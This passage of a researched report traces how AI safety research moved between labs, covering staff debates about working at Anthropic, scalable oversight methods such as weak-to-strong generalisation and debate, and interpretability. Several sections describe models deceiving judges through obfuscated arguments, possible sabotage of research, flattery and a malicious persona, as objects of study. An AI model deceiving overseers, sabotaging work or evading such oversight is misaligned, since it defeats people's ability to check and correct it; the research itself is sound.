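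Carlsmith does not think the decision to join depends on whether the company does more good than harm, because a person can do good work inside a harmful institution. This is a fair point about one researcher, but it is less reassuring about hundreds, because together they make the company stronger, whatever each of them works on.

Carlsmith is least comfortable with the fourth premise. Concentrating researchers at Anthropic could lead to groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company, and leave the whole field exposed if it goes wrong. Some researchers might also be more useful in a government or at a rival. Carlsmith responds that this particular job is notably better at Anthropic and that like-minded colleagues are a benefit, but otherwise accepts the drawbacks and describes this as "biting the bullet". Carlsmith also arranged to write freely about AI, needing the company's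 approval only for writing about work done there.

The history of RLHF somewhat supports the worry about concentration. OpenAI and Anthropic learned different things from the same method because capable people worked on it at both labs. If Ouyang, Wu and Lowe had also gone to Anthropic, OpenAI might have had nobody ready to continue the work, and the research would more likely have moved to Anthropic than spread across both labs.

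Carlsmith still sees a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future, and believes that no company has an adequate plan for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe. Carlsmith thinks a wiser world wouldn't allow anyone to build it yet. The case for working at Anthropic therefore depends heavily on the first premise, that somebody else would build it anyway.

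### Objections from former staff

Two people who left Anthropic in 2026 questioned that reasoning. Jacob Coxon, a researcher on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic before resigning in September. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that both companies' safety work is too weak to withstand the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the danger continue because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and objected to private companies making this decision alone.

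In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon said that Anthropic had not, as far as Coxon had seen, compromised on safety to stay ahead. Coxon feared that it might do so later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Coxon also said that what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. Coxon had only four months at the company on which to base these views. Coxon left two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes a financial motive for the criticism less likely, though Coxon still held shares in OpenAI.

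Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a team that built research infrastructure, and left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* in November (Zarkesh, 2026). Zarkesh took the point about rivals further, arguing that if staff believe Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead looks like altruism, and they can defend almost any compromise that does so. Zarkesh writes that the company's strategy drifted from doubt about whether to make models more capable at all, to staying near the frontier without speeding it up, to pursuing AI that improves itself.

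According to Zarkesh, the same belief discourages cooperation. Anthropic justifies its pace partly by saying that it can't trust others to lead, so thinking better of its rivals would weaken its case. That gives the company and its staff a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. But any agreement to slow down would leave room for judgement calls, so each company would have to trust the others to follow the spirit of the agreement.

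The success of this objection depends on whether Anthropic's rivals really are less careful. OpenAI's record on RLHF after the founders left counts slightly against the pessimistic view, and Fortune (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favours both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow development. Later departures from OpenAI's safety teams support the pessimistic view. The suspicion has certainly affected both sides. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI rushed to build a chatbot in late 2022 after hearing that Anthropic was working on one. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

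Safety research can also contribute to the race between AI labs. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF, a method that researchers had developed partly to make AI safer, and it helped turn a language model into a very popular product. A company that publishes such methods spreads better safety practice to its rivals, but may also speed up their progress.

### Anthropic's replies

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said. Stanciuc quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade is above 10%, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger believes the company is trying its best, but does not address in that reply whether Anthropic makes the danger worse.

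Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the company did not immediately answer the Associated Press. The company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

Amodei's general defence is what he calls a race to the top. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage, summarises it as the claim that safety advances by leading developers eventually reach other companies. RLHF and constitutional AI fit that claim fairly well, since OpenAI and Meta both used ideas or data that Anthropic had published. However, these are easy cases because both methods also improve the product. Rivals have much less reason to copy a safety measure that only slows a company down.

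According to the same report, Amodei announced several steps in early December to slow development of Anthropic's next generation of models. Zarkesh credits the company for delaying a large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. But Zarkesh also complains, according to IT之家, that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you hope to influence.

Zarkesh's own example is OpenAI's recent disclosure of how well its models predict text. Companies closely guard this measure of progress, but they could use it to agree on a pace. The letter calls the disclosure an olive branch because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. It also concedes that OpenAI may prefer this measure because it would suit OpenAI's competitive position, so some caution from Anthropic would be reasonable.

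## Scalable oversight at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, most of what a lab needed to know about RLHF had already been published. Scalable oversight was much less developed, because nobody had shown that people could supervise a model on work they could not judge themselves. In 2018, Jan Leike at DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI had both published proposals for doing this. Irving moved to DeepMind in late 2019, and Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021. In 2024, Leike joined Anthropic and Irving joined the British government's AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute a year later. Irving left in 2026 to start a nonprofit.

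### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed building up supervision in stages. They extended reward modelling, the core of RLHF, by training models to help with the judging:

1. People train a first agent (a model that takes actions) on a task they can judge unaided.
2. That agent helps them judge a harder task, and they train a second agent on their assisted judgements.
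3. The second agent helps them judge a still harder task, and so on.

Suppose the harder task is writing a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take people far too long, so helper models summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Each job is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the helpers in the ordinary way.

The method assumes that models can learn what users intend accurately enough, and that judging a result is easier than producing it, at least for many tasks. The second assumption fails for a bare yes-or-no question, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it. Leike and colleagues thought asking for an explanation as well would usually solve this. They also found some support in an analogy from computer science, where finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known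 methods, but checking a proposed route is quick. They took this analogy from Irving's paper on debate, which OpenAI had published six months earlier, so Leike's work already drew on Irving's before either researcher moved.

A flaw in an early agent could spread through the whole chain. If the first agent overlooks a type of mistake, people may reward the second agent for making it, and the second agent then helps to judge the third. Leike and colleagues hoped that training agents to find each other's mistakes would make the errors shrink rather than grow, but they left the question open.

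### Leike's plans at three companies

OpenAI already had a similar idea when Leike arrived, so his move brought a specialist to a lab that wanted the work. Christiano, who was about to leave, had developed iterated amplification, in which people and models solve a hard problem by splitting it into easier ones. Leike and colleagues had described recursive reward modelling as a version of iterated amplification.

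OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, named recursive reward modelling as the company's main direction for supervising difficult tasks. By then, one OpenAI model had summarised the chapters of a book so that people could judge a summary of the whole book. Another had written criticisms of its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average.

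The 2022 plan was also less ambitious in one respect. In 2018 Leike had wanted a method that would keep working as agents became superhuman. OpenAI now thought such a method was probably very hard to find, and proposed building a model good enough to do alignment research itself and having people review its work. OpenAI was again assuming that work is easier to judge than to produce, and said that this was especially useful here because alignment research is much easier to judge than to produce. Having a model write a research paper was one of the example tasks in the 2018 paper, whereas the 2022 plan relied mainly on models doing research to solve the alignment problem.

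In July 2023, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new OpenAI team, led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to build this automated researcher. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. The team planned to find a training method that could scale, check the resulting model for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings, and then test those checks on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. In AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview about the plan, Leike said OpenAI particularly wanted to hire machine learning experts who had done little alignment work. He evidently thought newcomers could learn the subject quickly.

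OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Leike joined Anthropic that month to "continue the superalignment mission", as Lazzaro (2024) reports in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*. His new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research.

| | DeepMind, 2018 | OpenAI, 2022 | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic, from 2024 |
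|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people judge | Recursive reward modelling | Recursive reward modelling, with debate and amplification as other options | Scalable oversight | Scalable oversight |
| Tasks people can't judge even with help | Hope that the reward model generalises | Little said | A research area called generalisation | Weak-to-strong generalisation |
| AI doing alignment research | An example of a hard task | One of three pillars | The main goal | One of three areas |
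| Checking the result | Testing, interpretability, formal proofs | Underinvested, by OpenAI's own account | Automated searches and deliberately misaligned models | Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards), among other work |

By 2023 the headline plans no longer used the name "recursive reward modelling", but all four include the idea of using models to help people judge other models. The largest addition is generalisation. Leike's earlier plans were meant to make human judgement good enough for every task, whereas work on weak-to-strong generalisation starts from the assumption that it won't be.

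### The weak-to-strong experiment

Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a model far more capable than they are in every field. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a substitute at OpenAI, in which a small model supervises a large one. Leike and Sutskever were among the authors. They ran each test in three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
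2. They trained a large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

The main measure was the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct answers − small model)

If a small model scores 60%, and a large model scores 80% when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the small model's labels, then the large model has recovered 15 of the 20 points with those labels, or 75% of the gap. A large model that only copied the small model would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

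A large model may do more than copy its weak labels, because it has probably already learned from ordinary text what an ethical action or a working program looks like, for example. The labels then only have to indicate which of these concepts people are asking about.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on OpenAI's own data for predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer. The computing power used to train the models varied by a factor of ten million.

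| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of the best extra method |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest models | Rose from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest model |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Improved, especially for larger models |
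| Preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Improved, but still far from closing the gap |

For the language questions, the extra method rewarded the large model for being confident in its own predictions even when they contradicted the weak labels. For chess, the researchers used a series of models of increasing size, each supervising the next. This approach is close to the staged supervision of the 2018 paper, but without people. It helped only a little on the language questions and not at all on the preference data.

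The result on preferences is the most worrying, because a company trying to align a superhuman model would need that kind of judgement. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF without further work would probably scale poorly to such models. Large models also began to copy their supervisors' mistakes when trained for too long. Stopping at the ideal moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language questions, but finding that moment required the correct answers, which supervisors of a superhuman model would lack. More encouragingly, larger models copied mistakes less than smaller ones did.

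The substitute differs from the real problem in two ways that probably make it too easy. First, future models may be very good at imitating people, since they learn from human writing, whereas a large model has had little practice at imitating a small model's errors. Second, the large models had read plenty of text by people who could do the test tasks well, and no such text exists for abilities that nobody has.

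### What Anthropic and OpenAI did next

Anthropic was already working on scalable oversight when Leike joined. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues there had tested whether people without expert knowledge could answer hard questions better with a model's help. Data Phoenix reported that the company's existing scalable oversight researchers were expected to report to Leike. At least two of the main contributors to the weak-to-strong paper, Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, also moved to Anthropic.

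Their later work there took the OpenAI experiment further. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen, Burns, Leike and colleagues removed the weak supervisor. Their method searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On three tasks, including a test of which answers people prefer, it did about as well as training on correct labels. Leike also co-wrote a 2025 study of how to measure abilities that a model has but doesn't show (ML Anthology, *Leike, Jan*). Another co-author was Schulman, who had helped write OpenAI's 2022 plan.

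In April 2026 Wen, Kirchner, Leike and others at Anthropic combined weak-to-strong generalisation with automated research by giving the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. They scored the copies by how much of the performance gap they recovered. Human researchers had recovered 23% in a week using the best existing methods, and the copies recovered 97% in about 800 hours of combined work. However, the copies' best method gave no clear improvement on one of Anthropic's production models, so some of the gain was probably specific to the test.

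In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved from this puzzle to problems that companies have, such as deception and flattery. Their automated researchers proposed training methods and data, and the best of these significantly reduced each of ten failures while largely preserving the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, because it is hard to tell whether automated research helps with other failures.

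OpenAI kept publishing work on Leike's agenda for a while after he left. In June 2024 it released *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, on a model that criticises computer code. In July it released a study in which Kirchner, Leike and colleagues trained a strong model to write solutions a weaker one could check. Both projects had probably been under way before the team closed. OpenAI does not seem to have published a successor to the weak-to-strong experiment on a similar scale, but it still works on the wider problem. When it later announced funding for outside researchers, it said that it devotes much of its internal alignment effort to methods that can keep pace with more capable models.

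This research seems to have mostly moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, though OpenAI may be continuing it in private. The idea also spread beyond both companies, since OpenAI had released code for the experiment. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mathematical study, shows that the main limits come from the weak model's accuracy and calibration (whether its confidence matches how often it is right) and from what the strong model is trained to optimise. It also gives a theoretical reason to avoid training for too long. Outsiders could continue the theory from OpenAI's paper and code alone, but they could not repeat the result on ChatGPT preferences because OpenAI had kept those data private.

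### Debate as a way to supervise AI

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Each model learns to win, and one model's gain is the other's loss.

In one of the paper's examples, two models, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have been wrong after any of the earlier statements, but doesn't need to know every fact about both places, because the models only have to continue until they reach a point the judge can settle.

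The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy for both models is to tell the truth.

A problem about prime numbers shows how a question that is slow to answer can become quick to judge. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below a million. Counting them would take the judge a long time, so Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those figures is wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some addition and whether that number is prime.

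Irving and colleagues generalised this with ideas from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory it takes to solve problems. H is a judge who can make only quick checks, q is the question, and x and y are the models' statements.

| Supervision | What the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | H(q) |
| One model gives an answer and the judge checks it | There is an x such that H(q, x) is true |
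| A second model replies | There is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) is true |

Each further turn lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them would take an astronomical amount of time. But the result assumes perfect players with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and said that only experiments could show whether debate would work with people.

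### The digit experiment

Their own experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, because language models in 2018 were too weak to argue. The judge, a small neural network, could see only a few pixels of each picture. Two players saw the whole picture, and one of them had to lie about the digit. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which then chose between their answers.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, with random pixels | Debate in which the liar can change its answer | Debate in which the liar must commit to an answer |
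|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

These are the judge's accuracy when working alone and the honest player's win rate. Making the liar commit at the start mattered a great deal, because it could no longer change its answer to fit the pixels already visible.

The experiment was an easy test for debate in some ways. Neither player could lie about a pixel, and the players were search programs with full access to the judge, so they did not have to learn how to persuade anyone. The comparison with random pixels also favors debate, because any gain could come partly from letting a player who knows the answer choose which pixels to show. A fairer comparison would give the judge a single adviser who might be lying. Irving and colleagues also tried the game with people, who argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They found lying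 extremely hard, but they played only informally.

### Obfuscated arguments

People found the most serious problem with debate by holding debates themselves. Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that he had hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to run debates between people about physics problems, in front of judges who did not know the answers. Barnes repeatedly found ways for a dishonest debater to win, changed the rules to prevent those wins, and tried again.

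After these changes, the dishonest debater could still win with one strategy, which was to make a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could find. The honest debater could say that the argument must be wrong but could not show where. The dishonest debater could then tell the judge that a real mistake would be easy to point out.

This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it contradicts the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The prime number example avoids the problem because Bob can always work out which half of the range is wrong. Irving thinks the same problem could affect other kinds of scalable oversight, including constitutional AI, once models are better than their supervisors at the task.

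The theory of debate has since moved towards debaters with limited abilities. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* at DeepMind in 2023. In the 2018 version, an honest debater might have to do an exponential amount of work to defend a true answer. The new rules keep that work within reasonable limits, even when the dishonest debater can do exponentially more. One debater sets out the reasoning as a long series of small steps, the other challenges a step, and the judge needs to check only a small part of the reasoning. The new method also handles steps with random results, which the 2018 method for checking simulations could not.

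The same three people returned to obfuscated arguments in 2025, after Irving had moved to the UK institute. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, one model (the prover) breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other (the estimator) gives a probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a probability to dispute, says whether it is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that smaller claim. A prover gains little by hiding a mistake, because the estimator can express uncertainty without losing. This works only if small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer. Many long arguments probably don't meet that condition, since a single wrong step can ruin them. Irving said in 2026 that nobody had a good solution yet.

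At the institute, Irving also helped to turn debate into a plan that a company could follow. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a company would have to show before letting an AI system do research that the system might sabotage. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) The company would need evidence for four claims:

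1. Training has made the system good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The system will not become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The work can tolerate the occasional mistake.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim. The paper cites Barnes's reports from OpenAI and thanks Barnes for comments, so some lessons from the physics debates reached a British government institute both in writing and through personal contact.

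### Debate at the labs Irving left

OpenAI kept working on debate after Irving left in 2019. Barnes and Christiano published accounts of their experiments in February and December 2020. Christiano left in January 2021, and Barnes later joined him at the Alignment Research Center. In its 2022 plan, OpenAI still listed debate among the techniques it wanted to use, but it described no debate experiments and gave priority to recursive reward modelling.

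Part of the debate idea survived at OpenAI in models that criticise other models' work. A written criticism is the first reply in a debate, without the later exchanges. Burns and colleagues cite the 2018 debate paper as an early source of this approach. OpenAI seems to have lost the full agenda when the last people who knew it well had gone, more than a year after its first author left.

DeepMind continued to work on debate after Irving left. In July 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues there published *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, which Irving did not co-author. They tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, as well as on questions about hidden texts, with weaker models as judges. On every task, debate beat a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could see a text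 that the judge could not, and results on the other tasks were mixed. The project had probably started before Irving left, but DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to AI safety also included debate, and Brown-Cohen and Piliouras were still at the company when they wrote the prover-estimator paper with Irving. Debate therefore spread from DeepMind to the UK institute, and the two groups kept using each other's results.

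Work on the theory continued in 2026 with *Debate is efficient with your time*, which builds on both of the newer methods and studies how little of a debate a judge needs to read.

### How far the papers travelled alone

Other researchers took up debate without working with Irving. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) presented a mathematical model of debate within eighteen months of the original paper. It also mentioned that Vojtěch Kovařík had already used debate to train an image classifier.

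The first large experiment with real arguments came from New York University. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, asked people to judge answers to difficult questions about stories they had not read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time. The study also included a fairer comparison, missing from the digit experiment, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases. Judges were then right 74% of the time.

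In debates, 46% of the judges' errors happened because the honest debater had made a mistake, which a more skilled debater might avoid. With a single adviser, 52% happened because the adviser had hidden the relevant evidence, which a more skilled adviser would presumably do more often. This suggests that debate may improve as models do, although a story contains its own evidence and gives a liar less room to obscure the truth than a physics problem does.

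Akbir Khan and colleagues tested that prediction with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using the same kind of question. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate.

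Neither group included Irving, but both had some connection to the earlier work. Several of the 2024 authors were at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Amodei, had co-written the original proposal. The New York paper cites the 2018 paper and Barnes and Christiano's accounts of their failed rules. Those accounts may have mattered a great deal, because they recorded the kind of knowledge about failed attempts that usually goes unwritten. Publication alone spread the theory and the basic experiment quite well, but it has been less successful with obfuscated arguments, where most of the visible progress still comes from people who have worked with Irving.

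### Comparing the two paths

Leike's agenda depended more than Irving's on where he worked. Weak-to-strong experiments can use small models, but testing whether a method improves a leading product requires access to that product's training. Leike left OpenAI for another frontier company, and several co-authors followed. Debate theory needs much less equipment, so Irving could continue it while working for the government, with colleagues at a company he had left.

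In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that he moved into government partly because he thought coordination on AI was important and short of resources. He left the institute two years later because it suited his partner to be back in the United States. Nothing suggests that the institute had lost interest in his work, so what happens to that work there should be a better test of his importance than most departures provide.

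Colleagues went with him, which already complicates the test. His nonprofit, Resolution, draws its staff from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. The nonprofit launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461*. It plans to pursue several lines of research, including debate, and hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. If enough of the institute's alignment researchers join, the British work on debate could end up moving to California.

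Irving told 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or nonprofits. He said they tend to think nobody else would continue their agendas, but their labs would probably continue some of the work. The history of debate research at DeepMind supports him, but at OpenAI debate faded after Barnes and Christiano left, and weak-to-strong generalisation apparently faded after Leike and his co-authors went to Anthropic. A lab seems able to replace a leader when experienced colleagues stay, but not when most of the group leaves.

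The two researchers now disagree about the prospects for alignment as well as where to work. Leike has written that alignment is not solved but increasingly looks solvable, and he expects automated researchers to do much of the remaining work. Resolution introduced itself by saying that alignment is not on track. It argues that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental.

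The central assumption, from Leike's 2018 paper, is that judging work is easier than producing it. Irving doubts that this holds for alignment research on superhuman models. Researchers who make a mistake in improving a model's abilities get a weak model, notice and try again, but they may not get another chance if they make a mistake in aligning a superintelligent model. Success with today's models may also be little evidence of success with later ones. At DeepMind, Irving helped to train a model called Sparrow that mostly avoided racist answers to factual questions, but it readily wrote racist poems after the team taught it to write poetry.

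Leike's side can reply that models have become much better at generalising since 2022, and that its methods produce measurable improvements now, while debate theory has not yet changed how any company trains its main models. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better but doesn't want to rely on it. He traces this disagreement to OpenAI, where he and Amodei argued about it in 2018 or 2019. Resolution also plans to use automated researchers, but mainly for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. It hopes that companies will then test its methods on their own models.

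## Interpretability at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Chris Olah has pursued one line of interpretability research at three companies. He worked at Google Brain until 2018, at OpenAI until the end of 2020, and then at Anthropic, which he co-founded. Neel Nanda learned the subject under Olah at Anthropic and now leads a similar team at Google DeepMind. In 2025 Nanda's team cut back its work on the technique Anthropic had invested in most, so at first sight the agenda seems to have split when its researchers went to different labs.

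### From Google Brain to OpenAI

At Google, Olah studied networks that recognise images. These networks pass an image through layers of neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert showed how to find out what a neuron responds to. They started with random noise and changed the pixels a little at a time to raise the neuron's activation. Depending on the neuron, the resulting image might show a field of curves or something like a dog's snout.

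Schubert and another Google colleague, Shan Carter, also moved to OpenAI, and most of the agenda moved there too. The group published one more large project with people at Google in 2019. After that, Google Brain did little work in this style, although others there continued with different methods.

At OpenAI the group began to study the connections between neurons. *Zoom In* (2020), the first of its Circuits articles, argued that networks contain features, meaning recognisable properties of the input such as a curve at a certain angle. The weights (the strengths of the connections) join features into circuits whose computations a person can follow. For example, one neuron detected cars by combining neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows near the top of its field of view raised its activation, as did wheels near the bottom. To check their explanation of how the network detected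 curves, the researchers later set the weights of a small network by hand, and its neurons responded to curves much as the trained ones did.

*Zoom In* also reported that, in the next layer, the network had spread its car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The group called this problem superposition, and researchers in the field have worked on it ever since.

### Language models and superposition

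Olah's best-known tool was of little use for language models, because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which Anthropic published in December 2021 with Nelson Elhage, Nanda and Catherine Olsson as lead authors, kept the approach but used different tools. The team worked out what each attention head did from the weights of very small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models). An attention head copies information from earlier words to later ones. In models with two layers, the team found pairs of heads that continue repeated text. For example, after "Mrs Dursley" appears, one head marks "Dursley" as the word that followed "Mrs". When the model reads "Mrs" again, the other head uses that mark to make "Dursley" more likely as the next word.

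Larger models have far more features than neurons, so they have to share. Suppose a model has two neurons and three features to represent. It can give each feature its own combination of activations:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| France | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A text that activates the France feature at strength 2 sets the two neurons to −1 and 1.73. Multiplying each activation by a feature's number for that neuron and adding the results gives the reading for that feature. The readings are 2 for France and −1 for both cats and code. Ignoring negative readings leaves only France, at the right strength.

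If cats and France both appear at strength 2, the neurons are at 1 and 1.73, and both readings fall to 1. If all three features appear equally, they cancel out and both neurons are at 0. A model can therefore store more features than it has neurons, as long as the features rarely appear together. *Toy Models of Superposition*, from Anthropic in 2022, showed that small networks learn to do this when features are rare.

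With a real model, researchers can see the activations but don't know the table. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that they train to work it out. It turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

rebuilt x = Df + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

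The λ term makes the SAE use as few features as it can. In the example, strengths of (0, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 1) for cats, France and code fit the activations (−1, 1.73) equally well. The strengths add up to 2 and 5, so with λ at 0.1 the penalties are 0.2 and 0.5, and training favours the first set, which uses only France. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and try to say what it represents.

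In October 2023 Anthropic used this method to split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, many of them easy to describe. By May 2024 it had found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. In March 2025 it published a method called circuit tracing, which links features into a graph of the steps behind an answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. Anthropic said circuit tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried.

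### OpenAI after Olah

Several of the Circuits authors stayed at OpenAI, including Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh, Chelsea Voss and Michael Petrov. In March 2021 they published a study of neurons that each responded to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing, including one that responded to Spider-Man. Their last Circuits article came out in April. OpenAI then seems to have published no major interpretability paper for two years.

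OpenAI still had the articles, the software and many of their authors, so a lack of know-how probably doesn't explain the gap. It may have had nobody senior who wanted the work done. Interpretability returned under Jan Leike, in the part of the company that also worked on scalable oversight. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (May 2023) had ten authors, among them Steven Bills, Cammarata, Goh, Dan Mossing, Leo Gao and Jeff Wu, who had earlier worked on RLHF. They showed GPT-4 a neuron's activations on some texts and asked it to explain the neuron. They had GPT-4 predict the activations on other texts from the explanation alone, and scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. Only about a thousand explanations scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

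In June 2024, less than three weeks after Anthropic published its results on Claude, Gao, Wu and others described an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4's activations. In 2025 OpenAI researchers used SAEs to find features that led a model to adopt a malicious persona. Gao led a separate project that year that trained models with most of their weights fixed at zero to make their circuits simpler.

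OpenAI has since lost more of this group. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) lists Wu and Mossing among its Anthropic authors. Cammarata, one of the founders of circuits research, works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that Anthropic has backed. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026), OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches that summer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named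 Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would assess its models from inside the company.

### Nanda's route to DeepMind

Nanda left Anthropic in 2022 and worked independently for several months. He found the public software for studying language models frustrating, so he wrote TransformerLens, a free library that lets researchers record or change any activation in a model. He credited its design largely to Garcon, a tool that Elhage and Olah had built for Anthropic's staff. Nanda had therefore made some of the company's know-how available to anyone.

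Nanda's best-known result from this period also didn't require a frontier model. He and four colleagues studied a tiny transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, so that 112 plus 2 makes 1. They found that the model turned the numbers into angles and added them as rotations. Nanda also published tutorials and a list of 200 open problems, and began to supervise newcomers, many of them through MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

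Nanda joined DeepMind in 2023. Others there, such as János Kramár and Vladimir Mikulik, were already working on interpretability, so his arrival can't explain the company's whole agenda. His team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), designing new versions and releasing Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. Two years after he left Anthropic, Nanda and his former colleagues were still working on the same technique.

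### DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders

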